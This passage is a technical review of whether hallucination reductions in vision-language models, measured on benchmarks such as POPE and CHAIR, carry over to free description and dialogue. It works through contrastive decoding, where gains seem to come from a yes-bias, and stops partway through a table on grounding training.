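# Do Hallucination Reductions Measured on Benchmarks Carry Over to Open-Ended Dialogue and Retrieval?

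## What the benchmarks test and what people use the models for

In AI, a hallucination is output that is false or that is not supported by a source in the model's input, such as an image or document. For example, an image-captioning model may describe a bench that isn't in the photograph, and a chatbot may credit a novel to the wrong author. Researchers call any change meant to reduce such errors a mitigation, whether it is to the model's training, the way it picks words, the prompt or the software around it.

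Most evidence for mitigations in vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) comes from short tasks with an answer key, such as saying whether a picture contains a chair, where the dog is, or how large a triangle's third angle is. A model that makes fewer errors on these tasks may well also make a more reliable assistant when someone asks it to describe a room or explain a form, but that needs separate evidence.

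People mostly ask for things these benchmarks don't test. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) presents 230,000 conversations between users and vision-language models, collected between February and September 2024 on a free public site where visitors chat with models and vote on them. Users asked for help with maths and code, asked about tables and diagrams, and wanted paintings identified and jokes explained. Most of the questions required reading text in the image. The average conversation in the larger part of the data had only 1.5 turns, but the average answer was 634 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). These conversations therefore differ from a yes/no benchmark more in the length of the answers than in the number of turns. The sample is skewed towards science and technical fields, where Chou and colleagues think most of the users work. Homework problems were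 also common, and they resemble benchmark maths items, so the gap between test and use is wider for some purposes than for others.

Newer figures cover far more people in less detail. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the leading uses of ChatGPT are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. Multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, accounts for 7.8% of messages and is growing fastest.

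### How an image becomes part of the text

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, so the system has to convert an image into the same form before the model can use it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical arrangement with three parts: a vision encoder, a small merging network and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them together, so the numbers for each patch also reflect the rest of the image. The merging network then combines each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 896 by 896 pixels gives 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches and, as *VTCBench* (2025) calculates, 784 tokens. The newer Qwen3.8 uses the same patch and block sizes, according to *ResVision* (2026).

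These visual tokens then sit next to the question's tokens in the language model's input. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), describing the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, notes that the model handles them like any other token embeddings. The model then generates text as usual. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system picks one, adds it to the input and repeats.

Each new word depends on the image, the question and everything the model has already written. A one-word answer has almost no earlier output to depend on, but by the three-hundredth word of a description there is a great deal, and that text alone can make some words likely. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption that put a fork beside a plate of broccoli. A model that predicted objects from the image alone did not predict a fork, but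 a model that predicted words from the preceding words did. Among the captioning systems of that time, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors that could be predicted from the preceding words.

### Contradicting the input and being wrong about the world

If a model describing a photograph of a railway station mentions a clock that is not there, a reader can find the error by checking the photograph. If the model is asked who designed the station and gives the wrong name, the answer is false but usually doesn't contradict anything in the photograph. A mitigation that makes the model rely more on the image can therefore stop it from adding the clock, but cannot supply the architect's name.

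Researchers don't agree on the terms for hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for text models, defines intrinsic hallucination as output that conflicts with the input, and extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. It separates both from factuality, which is correctness about the world. Under these definitions, a model that repeats an error from its training data is wrong but isn't hallucinating. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "extrinsic" differently, for an object in a caption whose existence the image can neither confirm nor rule out.

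Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited text-model papers from five major venues and found that only 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, such as "I don't know", but only four said their own work had done so. Anyone comparing hallucination rates from two papers has to check what each one counted as a hallucination.

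### The families of mitigation

Six families of method recur in this literature, and they act at different points.

Decoding methods change how the system picks the next token without changing the trained model. Contrastive decoding, for example, compares the model's scores on the original input with its scores on a deliberately degraded version. Visual grounding training teaches the model to output a bounding box, a rectangle around the image region that a phrase refers to. The hope is that a model that can locate objects will stop naming absent ones. Reasoning training rewards the model for correct final answers to problems that a program can check, often maths problems. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. One example in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) is RLAIF-V, which gets its preference judgements from open-source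 models.

Post-hoc correction checks and rewrites a model's answer after the model has written it. Woodpecker does this in five stages. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) reports that methods of this type need three to five model calls in a row, or outside models and detectors, for every answer. Retrieval-augmented generation fetches documents and adds them to the input so that the model can base its answer on them. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, note that retrieval may fail or add new errors when the relevant document is missing, outdated or inconsistent with others.

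Where a method acts gives some indication of whether it will work in a new setting. A decoding rule can run at every token, so it stays active throughout a long answer, though it may no longer help there. People rarely ask for bounding boxes in conversation, so any benefit from grounding training would have to come from changes the training made inside the model.

### What each test asks and how it scores the answer

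*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The main version asks six questions about each of 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection with labelled objects. Half of the questions name an object in the photograph, and half name one that is absent. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the whole collection, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph. The last method, called "adversarial", produces the hardest questions. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly with random objects and 74.4% with adversarial ones.

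POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects to which it answers yes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When half the correct answers are yes, a model that always answers yes has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 is 66.7, even though it doesn't distinguish between the questions at all. One of the five models answered yes every time on the two harder samples of questions. Li, Du and colleagues therefore also report how often each model answers yes.

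A bounding-box item gives the model an image and a phrase, say "the man in the red jacket to the left of the bench", and asks for the coordinates of one rectangle. The score is the overlap between the model's box and the annotated one, which *FORUM* (2026) defines in the standard way:

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

The usual overlap threshold is 0.5, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the model's box is the same size but 25 pixels too far right. The boxes share 7,500 pixels and together cover 12,500, so the overlap is 0.6 and the answer counts as correct. The scorer in *FORUM* gives zero to output that does not form a valid box. In standard sets such as RefCOCO, the picture contains the object, and a model can often find it from the category name alone. A variant in *LIHE* (2025) includes pictures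 without the object, for which the right answer is no box.

A visual maths question might show a triangle with angles of 50 and 60 degrees marked, ask for the third, and offer 60, 70, 80 and 90 as choices. Chou and colleagues describe benchmarks of this type as comparing the answer with a multiple-choice key or a fixed string. If only the final answer counts, a model that misdescribes the diagram before answering 70 still gets full marks.

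CHAIR scores free captions. Rohrbach and colleagues limited it to the 80 object types labelled in MSCOCO. A program searches the caption for words that name any of them, using a list of synonyms ("player" counts as a person), and compares the result with the image's object labels and with captions that people wrote for the same image. It produces two numbers:

CHAIRi = objects mentioned that are not in the image ÷ all objects mentioned

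CHAIRs = sentences with at least one such object ÷ all sentences

Their example is a caption that describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, when the image has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so CHAIRi is 0.33, and the only sentence contains an error, so CHAIRs is 1.00. A caption that mentions only the woman and the phone scores zero on both, even though it leaves out the rest of the scene. Neither score measures coverage, the share of what is in the image that the answer mentions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses a later, longer version of the test, which asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens and computes CHAIRs over whole captions instead of sentences.

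A fixed list of questions is not enough to test a conversation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, have a second model play a user with a goal, such as a visually impaired person who wants to find the restroom in the restaurant shown. This simulated user asks ordinary questions and follow-ups, asks about plausible objects that are absent, and sometimes asks a question with a false premise, such as "What is the man using to eat the cake?" when the image contains no man. A program then converts the whole transcript into a graph of objects, attributes and relations and finds the set of edits with the lowest total penalty that would turn it into the annotated graph of the image. Invented and omitted details both add to the penalty.

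A grader can check a cited answer against its sources. Suppose a user asks when a museum's new wing opened, and the assistant answers 2021 but links to a page that gives 2019. The grader can split the answer into claims, check each against the passage cited for it, and report the share that are supported. An answer can pass this check and still be false, because the page itself may be wrong. Alansari and Luqman describe a similar test, the Hallucination Leaderboard, which publicly ranks models by how often their document summaries contain hallucinations, as estimated by another model. Some models have rates below a few percent on this narrow task.

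| Test | Typical answer | Turns | False premise in the question? | Can declining be right? | Outside documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | One word | One | No | No | None |
| Bounding box | Four coordinates | One | Only in sets with absent targets | Only in those sets, by drawing no box | None |
| Visual maths | A letter or number | One | Not normally | No | None |
| Caption with CHAIR | A sentence to a few paragraphs | One | No | Nothing to decline, but omissions are free | None |
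| Simulated conversation | Sentences over many turns | Several | Yes | Yes | None |
| Cited answer | Often a paragraph or more | One or more | Possible | Yes, if the documents lack the answer | Yes |

Caption length alone can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. When Li, Du and colleagues asked LLaVA, an early open model, for a short caption, 32.7% of its captions mentioned an absent object. When they asked for a brief description, the average length rose from 64 to 91 and the rate rose to 62.7%. Longer captions have more chances to include an error, but that explains only part of the increase, since the share of mentioned objects that were absent also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%.

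Allowing models to decline questions can reverse their ranking. On the short factual questions in HalluLens, the text model Llama-3.1-405B refused 57% of the time and answered 27% of the remaining questions wrong. GPT-4o refused 4% and answered 45% of the rest wrong. As a share of all questions, roughly 12% of Llama's answers and 43% of GPT-4o's were wrong, but GPT-4o also gave more correct answers, 53% against 32%. POPE cannot measure this difference because all its questions have yes-or-no answers.

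Models differ even more in how they handle false premises. Bang and colleagues asked models to describe things that do not exist, such as a printer from an invented brand. Llama-3.1-405B answered as if they existed in 7% of cases, and the small Mistral-7B did so in 86%.

### What it means for a gain to transfer

A gain transfers when the mitigated model also hallucinates less than its base model, the same model without the mitigation, in a setting other than the one where the gain first appeared. The amount can be worked out from four error rates. Suppose a method lowers errors on a benchmark from 20% to 15%. That is a relative cut of 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. In dialogue the same method lowers errors from 40% to 38%, a relative cut of 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. Dividing the second by the first gives the share that carried over:

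5% ÷ 25% = one fifth

In percentage points, the same data give a higher ratio of two fifths, because the error rate fell by two points in dialogue and five on the benchmark. Relative reductions are safer to compare here because the two error rates rarely measure the same thing. One may be the share of wrong yes/no answers and the other the share of false claims in a paragraph. If errors in dialogue rise, the ratio is negative, so an increase from 40% to 42% gives minus one fifth. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the benchmark gain is tiny, since dividing by a number near zero makes almost any change look large.

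A low figure can have two explanations. Sometimes there was no real gain. A model might answer yes for every present object in POPE and for 40% of the absent ones, which gives it a 20% error rate on a balanced test. If it becomes slightly more likely to answer no, it might answer yes for 96% of present objects and 26% of absent ones, and its error rate would fall to (4% + 26%) ÷ 2 = 15%. This is the same improvement as in the example, but the model may be no better at detecting objects. In other cases the gain is real but doesn't carry over to the new setting. The model has become better at judging whether a chair is there when a question names the chair, but in free description no question names it. Telling these explanations apart requires a closer look at the benchmark result as well as a test in the new setting, and a poor grader can obscure both results.

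Transfer between two benchmarks is easier to test, and such tests already show that training on one visual task can harm performance on another. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on the RefCOCO box tasks lowered a model's POPE accuracy below that of the base model. Adding the paper's own training objective raised it above the base model's. Both tests are short and closed, however, so we can't tell from this result whether the same effects occur in free description or dialogue.

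Alansari and Luqman make the broader claim that methods based on prompting and decoding often show gains on structured or well-defined tasks but become less effective in open-ended generation. They argue that open-ended answers go wrong because the model lacks knowledge, which no instruction or decoding rule can supply. Their survey covers text models and gives no experiment to support the claim. Its examples of structured tasks are summarisation and information extraction, which are quite different from yes/no questions about objects such as chairs. Kim and colleagues offer some support for Alansari and Luqman's explanation. They separated errors that the model corrects under some rewording, instruction or decoding setting from errors that persist under all of them, and the mitigation methods they tested worked far better on the first group.

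For images, sources disagree about whether short-answer benchmarks overstate or understate how well a method reduces hallucinations in long outputs. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) argues that existing mitigations, including decoding changes, mainly target errors that come from language habits in long outputs, and that they are less effective on short answers, where the model depends more on visual features. If so, a method could do better in a long description than its POPE score indicates. Alansari and Luqman's statement suggests the opposite.

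## Decoding methods: where their benchmark gains come from

Several research groups have tested contrastive decoding on both POPE and free captions, so their results directly test whether gains on short answers carry over to longer text. Some groups also replaced the contrast with crude substitutes that use no information from the image, such as random noise, and these often did as well on POPE as the real method. In captions, the most widely used versions of contrastive decoding did no better than greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

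### How contrastive decoding picks a word

A language model gets its next-token probabilities from scores. A standard function, softmax, raises *e* to the power of each token's score and divides by the total. Contrastive decoding runs the model on both the real and the degraded input, with the same text so far, and combines the two scores for each token:

new score = (1 + α) × z(clean) − α × z(degraded)

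Here z is the token's score in each run, and α, usually 1, sets the strength of the contrast. The reasoning is that a model given a degraded image relies more on language patterns, so subtracting the scores from that run should remove the influence of those patterns and leave what the image supports.

The three best-known versions differ in how they degrade the input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) puts a misleading instruction before the question. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) gives the example "You are a confused object detector". After the first few layers of the language model, self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the visual tokens that received the least attention.

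Suppose a model is describing a desk with a laptop and a mug but no computer mouse, and has written "Next to the laptop is a". The scores below are invented, and α is 1.

| Next word | Clean score | Degraded score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse (absent) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| mug (present) | 4.6 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| plum (nonsense here) | 1.0 | −4.0 | 6.0 |

With the clean image, "mouse" leads at 59%, followed by "mug" at 40% and "plum" at 1%. Degrading the image lowers the score of "mug" but hardly changes that of "mouse", because the word "laptop" already makes "mouse" likely. After the contrast, "mug" leads at 46%, but "plum" has also risen from 1% to 37% because its score was so low in the degraded run.

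To prevent this, the methods add a plausibility constraint, which removes any token that was too unlikely in the clean run:

keep a token only if p(token) ≥ β × p(most probable token)

With β at the usual 0.1, the cut-off in the example is 5.9%. That removes "plum" and leaves "mug" with 73% and "mouse" with 27%.

The contrast fixed the error only because degrading the image lowered the score of "mug" by 1.6 points and that of "mouse" by 0.2. If both words had lost the same amount, their relative odds would not have changed, and if "mouse" had lost more, the method would have strengthened the error. The constraint also limits contrastive decoding to re-ranking words that are already fairly likely under the model. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) shows that when β is 0.1, a word less than a tenth as likely as the most likely word cannot be chosen at any value of α.

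### Higher POPE scores from more "yes" answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested VCD and SID on POPE with greedy decoding. VCD made the open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B answer yes more often on two sets of questions, but accuracy rose on one set and fell on the other. Half of POPE's questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent objects, so the numbers of wrong yes and wrong no answers can be calculated from accuracy and the share of yes answers. The last two columns below were calculated this way.

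| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects missed | Absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 23.7% | 2.1% |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 15.1% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 8.7% | 35.3% |

On the COCO questions VCD more than tripled the rate of hallucinated objects, and accuracy still rose because the model missed fewer present ones.

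Adding the same amount to the model's score for "yes" on every question would produce the same pattern. The model answers by comparing its "yes" and "no" scores, so this increase changes only narrow "no" answers. Each change corrects an error if the object is present and creates one if it is absent. When a model answers "yes" too rarely, as LLaVA does on the COCO questions, most of its narrow "no" answers are about objects that are present, so the increase helps. On the GQA questions, the model already answered "yes" too often, and the same increase created more errors than it corrected.

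Yin and colleagues trace the push towards "yes" to the run on the degraded image. A model given a noisy image misses many objects and answers "no". With VCD's noised images alone, LLaVA answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions. VCD subtracts the scores from this run, and because they favour "no", the subtraction makes "yes" more likely in the final answer. In one example, LLaVA wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a clean image, then three, two and none as noise increased. The noise made the model miss fruit without inventing any, whereas the theory behind VCD requires the degraded run to hallucinate more.

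Two deliberately crude methods did as well. One follows the question with a request to answer yes if possible. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. On the COCO-random questions, the second method reached 89.6%, one point above VCD. With the larger 13B version of LLaVA, the added request reached 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for VCD. Neither method takes any more information from the image, so these gains can't come from the model seeing it better.

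### Does the correction depend on whether the model is wrong?

A method that pushes answers towards yes on average could still help correct errors if it pushed false yes answers less than true ones. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, using LLaVA-v1.5-7B and 9,000 COCO questions from POPE. They measured how far each method moved the gap between "yes" and "no" on every question the model had answered yes, about 260 of them wrongly and 3,453 correctly.

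Bendre and colleagues' selectivity score is the probability that a method pushes a randomly chosen incorrect "yes" further away from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct "yes". A score of 0.5 means the method cannot separate the two groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. VCD scored 0.523, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5. ICD scored 0.639 and SID 0.691. A correction that they built to be selective, using an estimate of whether the object was present, scored about 0.89, so the test can detect a useful correction.

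The ICD and SID scores are above chance, but their corrections rarely help. ICD moves false and correct answers by almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.11 compared with a typical gap of 3.16 between "yes" and "no". SID pushes correct answers towards "yes" by 3.11 and false ones by 1.61. VCD pushes 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes".

One reason is that the degraded run still contains much of the information about which objects are present. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state in those runs could tell present from absent objects well above chance, scoring 0.78 for VCD, 0.80 for SID and 0.94 for ICD on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Subtracting one run from the other largely cancels the information they share.

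Bendre and colleagues then replaced the whole contrastive term with one constant for every question. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. They chose that constant by trying many values on the same questions, which favours it somewhat. A second test avoids this problem by using the average value of each method's contrastive term as the constant. VCD's accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48% and SID's from 85.89% to 86.43%, while ICD's fell by 0.11 points. So for VCD and SID, the term's variation from question to question, the only part that could respond to the image, lowered accuracy.

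Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that this internal analysis covers one model and one set of images, and other contrastive methods can behave differently. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five decoding methods on yes/no questions. AvisC, which builds its degraded run from the model's attention to the image, improved the model's ability to tell present from absent objects, raising correct yes answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowering false yes answers from 8.1% to 7.0%. VCD and SID raised both rates. SID had the highest overall accuracy, 84.7% against AvisC's 84.5%, so a ranking by accuracy would have put SID first even though it produced more hallucinations than AvisC.

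Shin also found a small gain that a push towards yes doesn't explain. Shin's version removes the image from the second run. On 2,400 adversarial questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.58% to 84.50% and cut false yes answers from 141 to 125. It changed 32 answers from yes to no and 22 from no to yes. With noised images, accuracy fell to 80.71% and false yes answers rose to 220. But the result depends on the model. On LLaVA-NeXT, removing the image changed 69 answers, all from no to yes, and increased false yes answers.

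Results vary similarly for models that take sound as input. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026), one contrastive decoding method raised Audio Flamingo 3's average accuracy on a listening benchmark from 74.2% under greedy decoding to 76.8%, and another lowered it to 67.4%.

### The choice of baseline

A large part of the published gains comes from the comparison with direct sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Yin and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA is asked whether an image contains a cell phone and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always gives the correct answer, "no", while sampling gets it wrong 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the plausibility constraint removes every option below 9.12%, including "yes", so sampling always answers correctly even without the contrast.

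On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the constraint alone raised sampling accuracy on the GQA-adversarial questions from 75.1% to 76.3%, and the full VCD method raised it to 76.4%. On the easier GQA-random questions, the constraint produced 1.6 of VCD's 2.8 points, so it doesn't always explain nearly all of the gain, contrary to what Yin and colleagues suggest. Greedy decoding was far more accurate than either, at 80.9% on GQA-adversarial and 89.4% on GQA-random.

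The baseline also matters for newer methods. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) subtract the scores of a run without the image from those of a run with it, and strengthen the contrast when the two runs agree. They report gains of up to 8.38 points on POPE, all against direct sampling. On the three COCO sets, LLaVA-1.5 scores 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.8% with their stronger version. Yin and colleagues report 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.6% for the same model with plain greedy decoding. The two groups used different code, so the match is only suggestive, but it leaves little sign of a gain beyond greedy decoding.

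NoLan has no plausibility constraint, but the contrast itself can make sampling less random. Ren and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. On a set of open-ended questions, entropy fell from 4.19 to 0.79 with NoLan. Sampling from such a concentrated distribution will often give the same token as greedy decoding.

Ren and colleagues also offer evidence for the theory behind contrastive decoding, which is that language habits contribute to errors. When LLaVA answered incorrectly on POPE, the probabilities with and without the image were much closer together than when it answered correctly. Shin likewise could predict wrong answers fairly well from how much the image changed the probability of the chosen answer.

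Their further argument, that the vision encoder had detected the objects correctly, is weaker. It rests on a test in which the encoder, used on its own, was right in 83% of the cases that LLaVA got wrong. If "present" counts as the positive answer, the reported precision and recall imply that LLaVA had missed a real object in about four-fifths of these cases. In the remaining fifth, where LLaVA had invented an object, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time. For hallucinated objects, the test suggests that the encoder is at fault as well as the language model.

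### What happens in free descriptions

Bendre and colleagues also asked three models to describe 500 COCO photographs in detail. The table shows the share of captions that mention at least one object that is not in the photograph. All rows except greedy decoding use sampling, and β is 0.1 in the rows with a constraint.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
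| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding was best on every model. On Qwen and InternVL3, the constraint alone came close to greedy decoding, and adding a contrast removed most or all of the constraint's improvement. The one exception was SID on LLaVA, which did better than the constraint alone.

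To test whether the content of the contrast mattered, Bendre and colleagues replaced it with random noise of similar size and kept the constraint. On LLaVA, noise matched to VCD gave 51.4%, well below VCD's 57.2%. SID beat the constraint alone, but noise matched to SID did about as well, with 51.5% against SID's 51.8%.

They also checked whether the contrast raised or lowered the scores of real and hallucinated objects. For every method and model, it raised the scores of hallucinated objects in the captions more often than it lowered them. But a word whose score went up was also more likely to end up in the caption, which weakens this evidence. A second count avoids the problem by including all objects among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, the scores of most real and most hallucinated objects still moved in the same direction.

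But the choice between two words depends on the difference in how far they move, as in the "mug" and "mouse" example, and the direction alone doesn't show this. By that standard, SID does somewhat better than Bendre and colleagues conclude. Its average adjustment favoured real objects over hallucinated ones by 0.70 on LLaVA, 0.34 on Qwen and 0.66 on InternVL3. For VCD and ICD, the difference was below 0.1 in either direction on every model. These averages pool words from different points in the captions, so they don't show how often SID would change the right word. SID's contrast seems to contain some information about the image, but too little to beat greedy decoding in the finished captions.

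Other groups have compared VCD with greedy decoding on captions generated by LLaVA-1.5. Two of the comparisons come from papers that propose rival methods, *HALC* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) and *FADE* (2026).

| Study | Captions with an absent object, greedy | With VCD |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, *HALC* | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| Yin and colleagues | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| *FADE* | 49.8% | 58.6% |
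| Bendre and colleagues | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Shin | 51.4% | 52.6% |

The levels differ because the studies used different settings, but VCD was worse in all five. Some of the differences are small. Shin's version of VCD used a different noise level from the original, and its result could easily be due to chance. The VCD figure in *HALC* varied a lot between runs. Together, the studies do not support the claim that VCD reduces hallucination in captions.

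Results are similar on LLaVA-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 60 varied questions about 24 images. Yin and colleagues report scores of 65.7 for greedy decoding, 64.9 for SID and 64.6 for VCD. Bendre and colleagues used the same questions to test the constraint without any contrast. LLaVA scored 56.1 with sampling, 56.7 with the constraint and 62.1 with greedy decoding, and the order was the same for Qwen (73.9, 80.6 and 83.6) and InternVL3 (76.3, 77.1 and 79.3). Bendre and colleagues note that these scores depend on a single grader and that CHAIR can only find hallucinations among 80 types of object.

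Shin's image-removal method is the most informative case for transfer because it produced a real gain on POPE over a greedy baseline, cutting LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors on the adversarial questions by about 6% in relative terms. In the same model's captions, however, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 25.7% to 28.2%, a relative increase of about 10%, even though the captions became 16% shorter. A variant that applied the contrast at fewer tokens gave exactly the same POPE answers and restored most of the caption length, but 27.7% of the mentioned objects were still not in the image.

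Part of the explanation may be that the runs with and without the image become more alike as a caption gets longer. In 50 captions, Shin found that the two runs' predictions moved closer together after the first 25 tokens. By then the caption itself, which both runs take as input, contains a lot of information about the scene. The closer the two sets of probabilities are, the less subtracting one from the other changes. The contrast is therefore weakest where the model relies most on its own text, which is where a mitigation would be most useful. NoLan increases α when the runs are similar, but its formula limits α to 1.6, and no value of α helps if the probabilities are identical.

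The contrast also acts on every word in a caption, not only the names of objects, and changes to the other words can affect which objects the model mentions later. In *CONCOR*, all five contrastive methods tested made captions more descriptive, with more adjectives, numbers and spatial phrases. To test whether such wording affects hallucination, Chen, Li and colleagues had a model continue captions from either a neutral opening or one with extra descriptive words but no extra objects. The continuations were equally long, but 31.7% of those after the descriptive opening mentioned an absent object, compared with 20.0% after the neutral one. The share of mentioned objects that were absent was almost the same, at 24.1% after the descriptive opening and 23.7% after the neutral one. This suggests that the increase came mostly from the model mentioning more objects after a descriptive opening, which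 gave it more chances to get one wrong.

### Newer methods that beat greedy decoding

Some decoding methods, including the early example HALC, do reduce hallucination in captions compared with greedy decoding. When the model generates a word that might name or describe something in the image, a separate object detector finds the matching region. The model then predicts the word from several crops around that region, and HALC contrasts the predictions that differ most. Another model scores how well each candidate caption fits the whole image. HALC lowered the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 20.8% to 13.8% on LLaVA-1.5, and from 30.9% to 17.8% on MiniGPT-4. A standard measure of similarity to human captions hardly changed. Unlike VCD, HALC gets new evidence about the image from closer views and two other models, so its results are weak evidence on whether contrast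 alone works. It also takes considerably more computing.

*SAKED* (2026) reports a reduction without extra training by favouring knowledge that stays stable inside the model as it processes a token. Averaged over five models, 35.0% of its captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 42.8% for greedy decoding. *FADE* weakens the parts of the language model that it identifies as the source of language habits. It lowered both CHAIR scores on all three models tested, most on InstructBLIP, where the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 38.5% to 14.0%.

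Because CHAIR ignores omissions, coverage matters as much here as the hallucination rate. In the *FADE* tests, a rival method, VISTA, cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an absent object from 49.8% to 19.2%, but the share of objects in the images that the captions mentioned also fell, from 80.6% to 62.6%. *Instruction-Evidence Contrastive Dual-Stream Decoding for Grounded Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) reports that a new contrastive method lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with a hallucination from 44.5% to 5.6% on AMBER, a benchmark that also checks attributes and relations, again with some loss of coverage. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) reports lower hallucination rates than its baselines on AMBER with about the same coverage, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

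*HaloProbe* (2026) addresses both problems by comparing each method with a baseline that uses the same decoding strategy and by reporting an F1 score that falls when captions leave out real objects. However, its comparisons all use single descriptions of photographs, not conversations.

Length is harder to control for. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a method that lowers CHAIR scores but also cuts the average caption from 61 words to 30 and the share of real objects mentioned from 78% to 70%. To check whether brevity explained the result, the researchers limited all methods to 64 tokens, which cut off many of the baseline's captions. Under this limit, 28.0% of the baseline's captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 21.5% of the new method's. But the baseline's captions still averaged about 50 words and the new method's about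 28, so some of the difference may still come from length.

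## Training models to locate objects: the effect on free description

Unlike a decoding method, grounding training changes the model itself. It teaches models to locate objects, but in a controlled comparison from 2024, it had little effect on how often their captions mentioned objects that weren't in the image.

### The two grounding objectives

Most grounding training uses referring-expression tasks, grounded captioning, or both. In referring-expression tasks, the model either draws a box for a given phrase, as RefCOCO tests, or writes a phrase for a given box. In grounded captioning, the model writes a caption with a box for every object it mentions, for example "a dog [0.10, 0.35, 0.48, 0.90] on a sofa [0.00, 0.20, 1.00, 0.95]". The four numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the image's width and height, and many models generate them as ordinary text.

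A model can write "sofa" after "a dog on a" from word patterns alone, but it needs the image to locate the sofa. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) explains that grounding is appealing because a model that locates what it describes gives some proof of having identified it. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, objected that the evidence for less hallucination after grounding training came mainly from yes/no questions about objects, and tested the idea on free-form captions.

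### The same training with and without boxes

Geigle and colleagues built vision-language models on three small language models, Vicuna 1.5 7B, Llama-3 8B and Phi-3-mini. All three are far behind current models, so the experiment's design is now more useful than its error rates. Every version learned from the same 593,000 short captions of MSCOCO photographs, long captions, and yes/no questions. Some versions also received 640,000 referring-expression examples, 150,000 grounded captions, or both. The version with both had more than twice as much training data as the base model, so any general benefit of extra training would have improved its results.

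They tested the models on MSCOCO and on Objects365, which labels 365 types of object and which the models had not seen in training. CHAIR's word lists cover only 80 types, so they wrote a version that matches by meaning. It extracts each noun phrase from a caption and looks for a close match, first among the objects in the image and then among all the others. They also used FaithScore, in which a language model splits the caption into single facts, such as "There is a man", and another model checks each one against the image.

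The table shows how often the models' boxes were correct and what share of the objects they mentioned were absent (CHAIRi).

| Language model | Grounding data | Correct boxes, RefCOCO | Absent objects, MSCOCO | Absent objects, Objects365 | Absent objects, Objects365, long captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | – | 3.68% | 12.44% | 26.10% |
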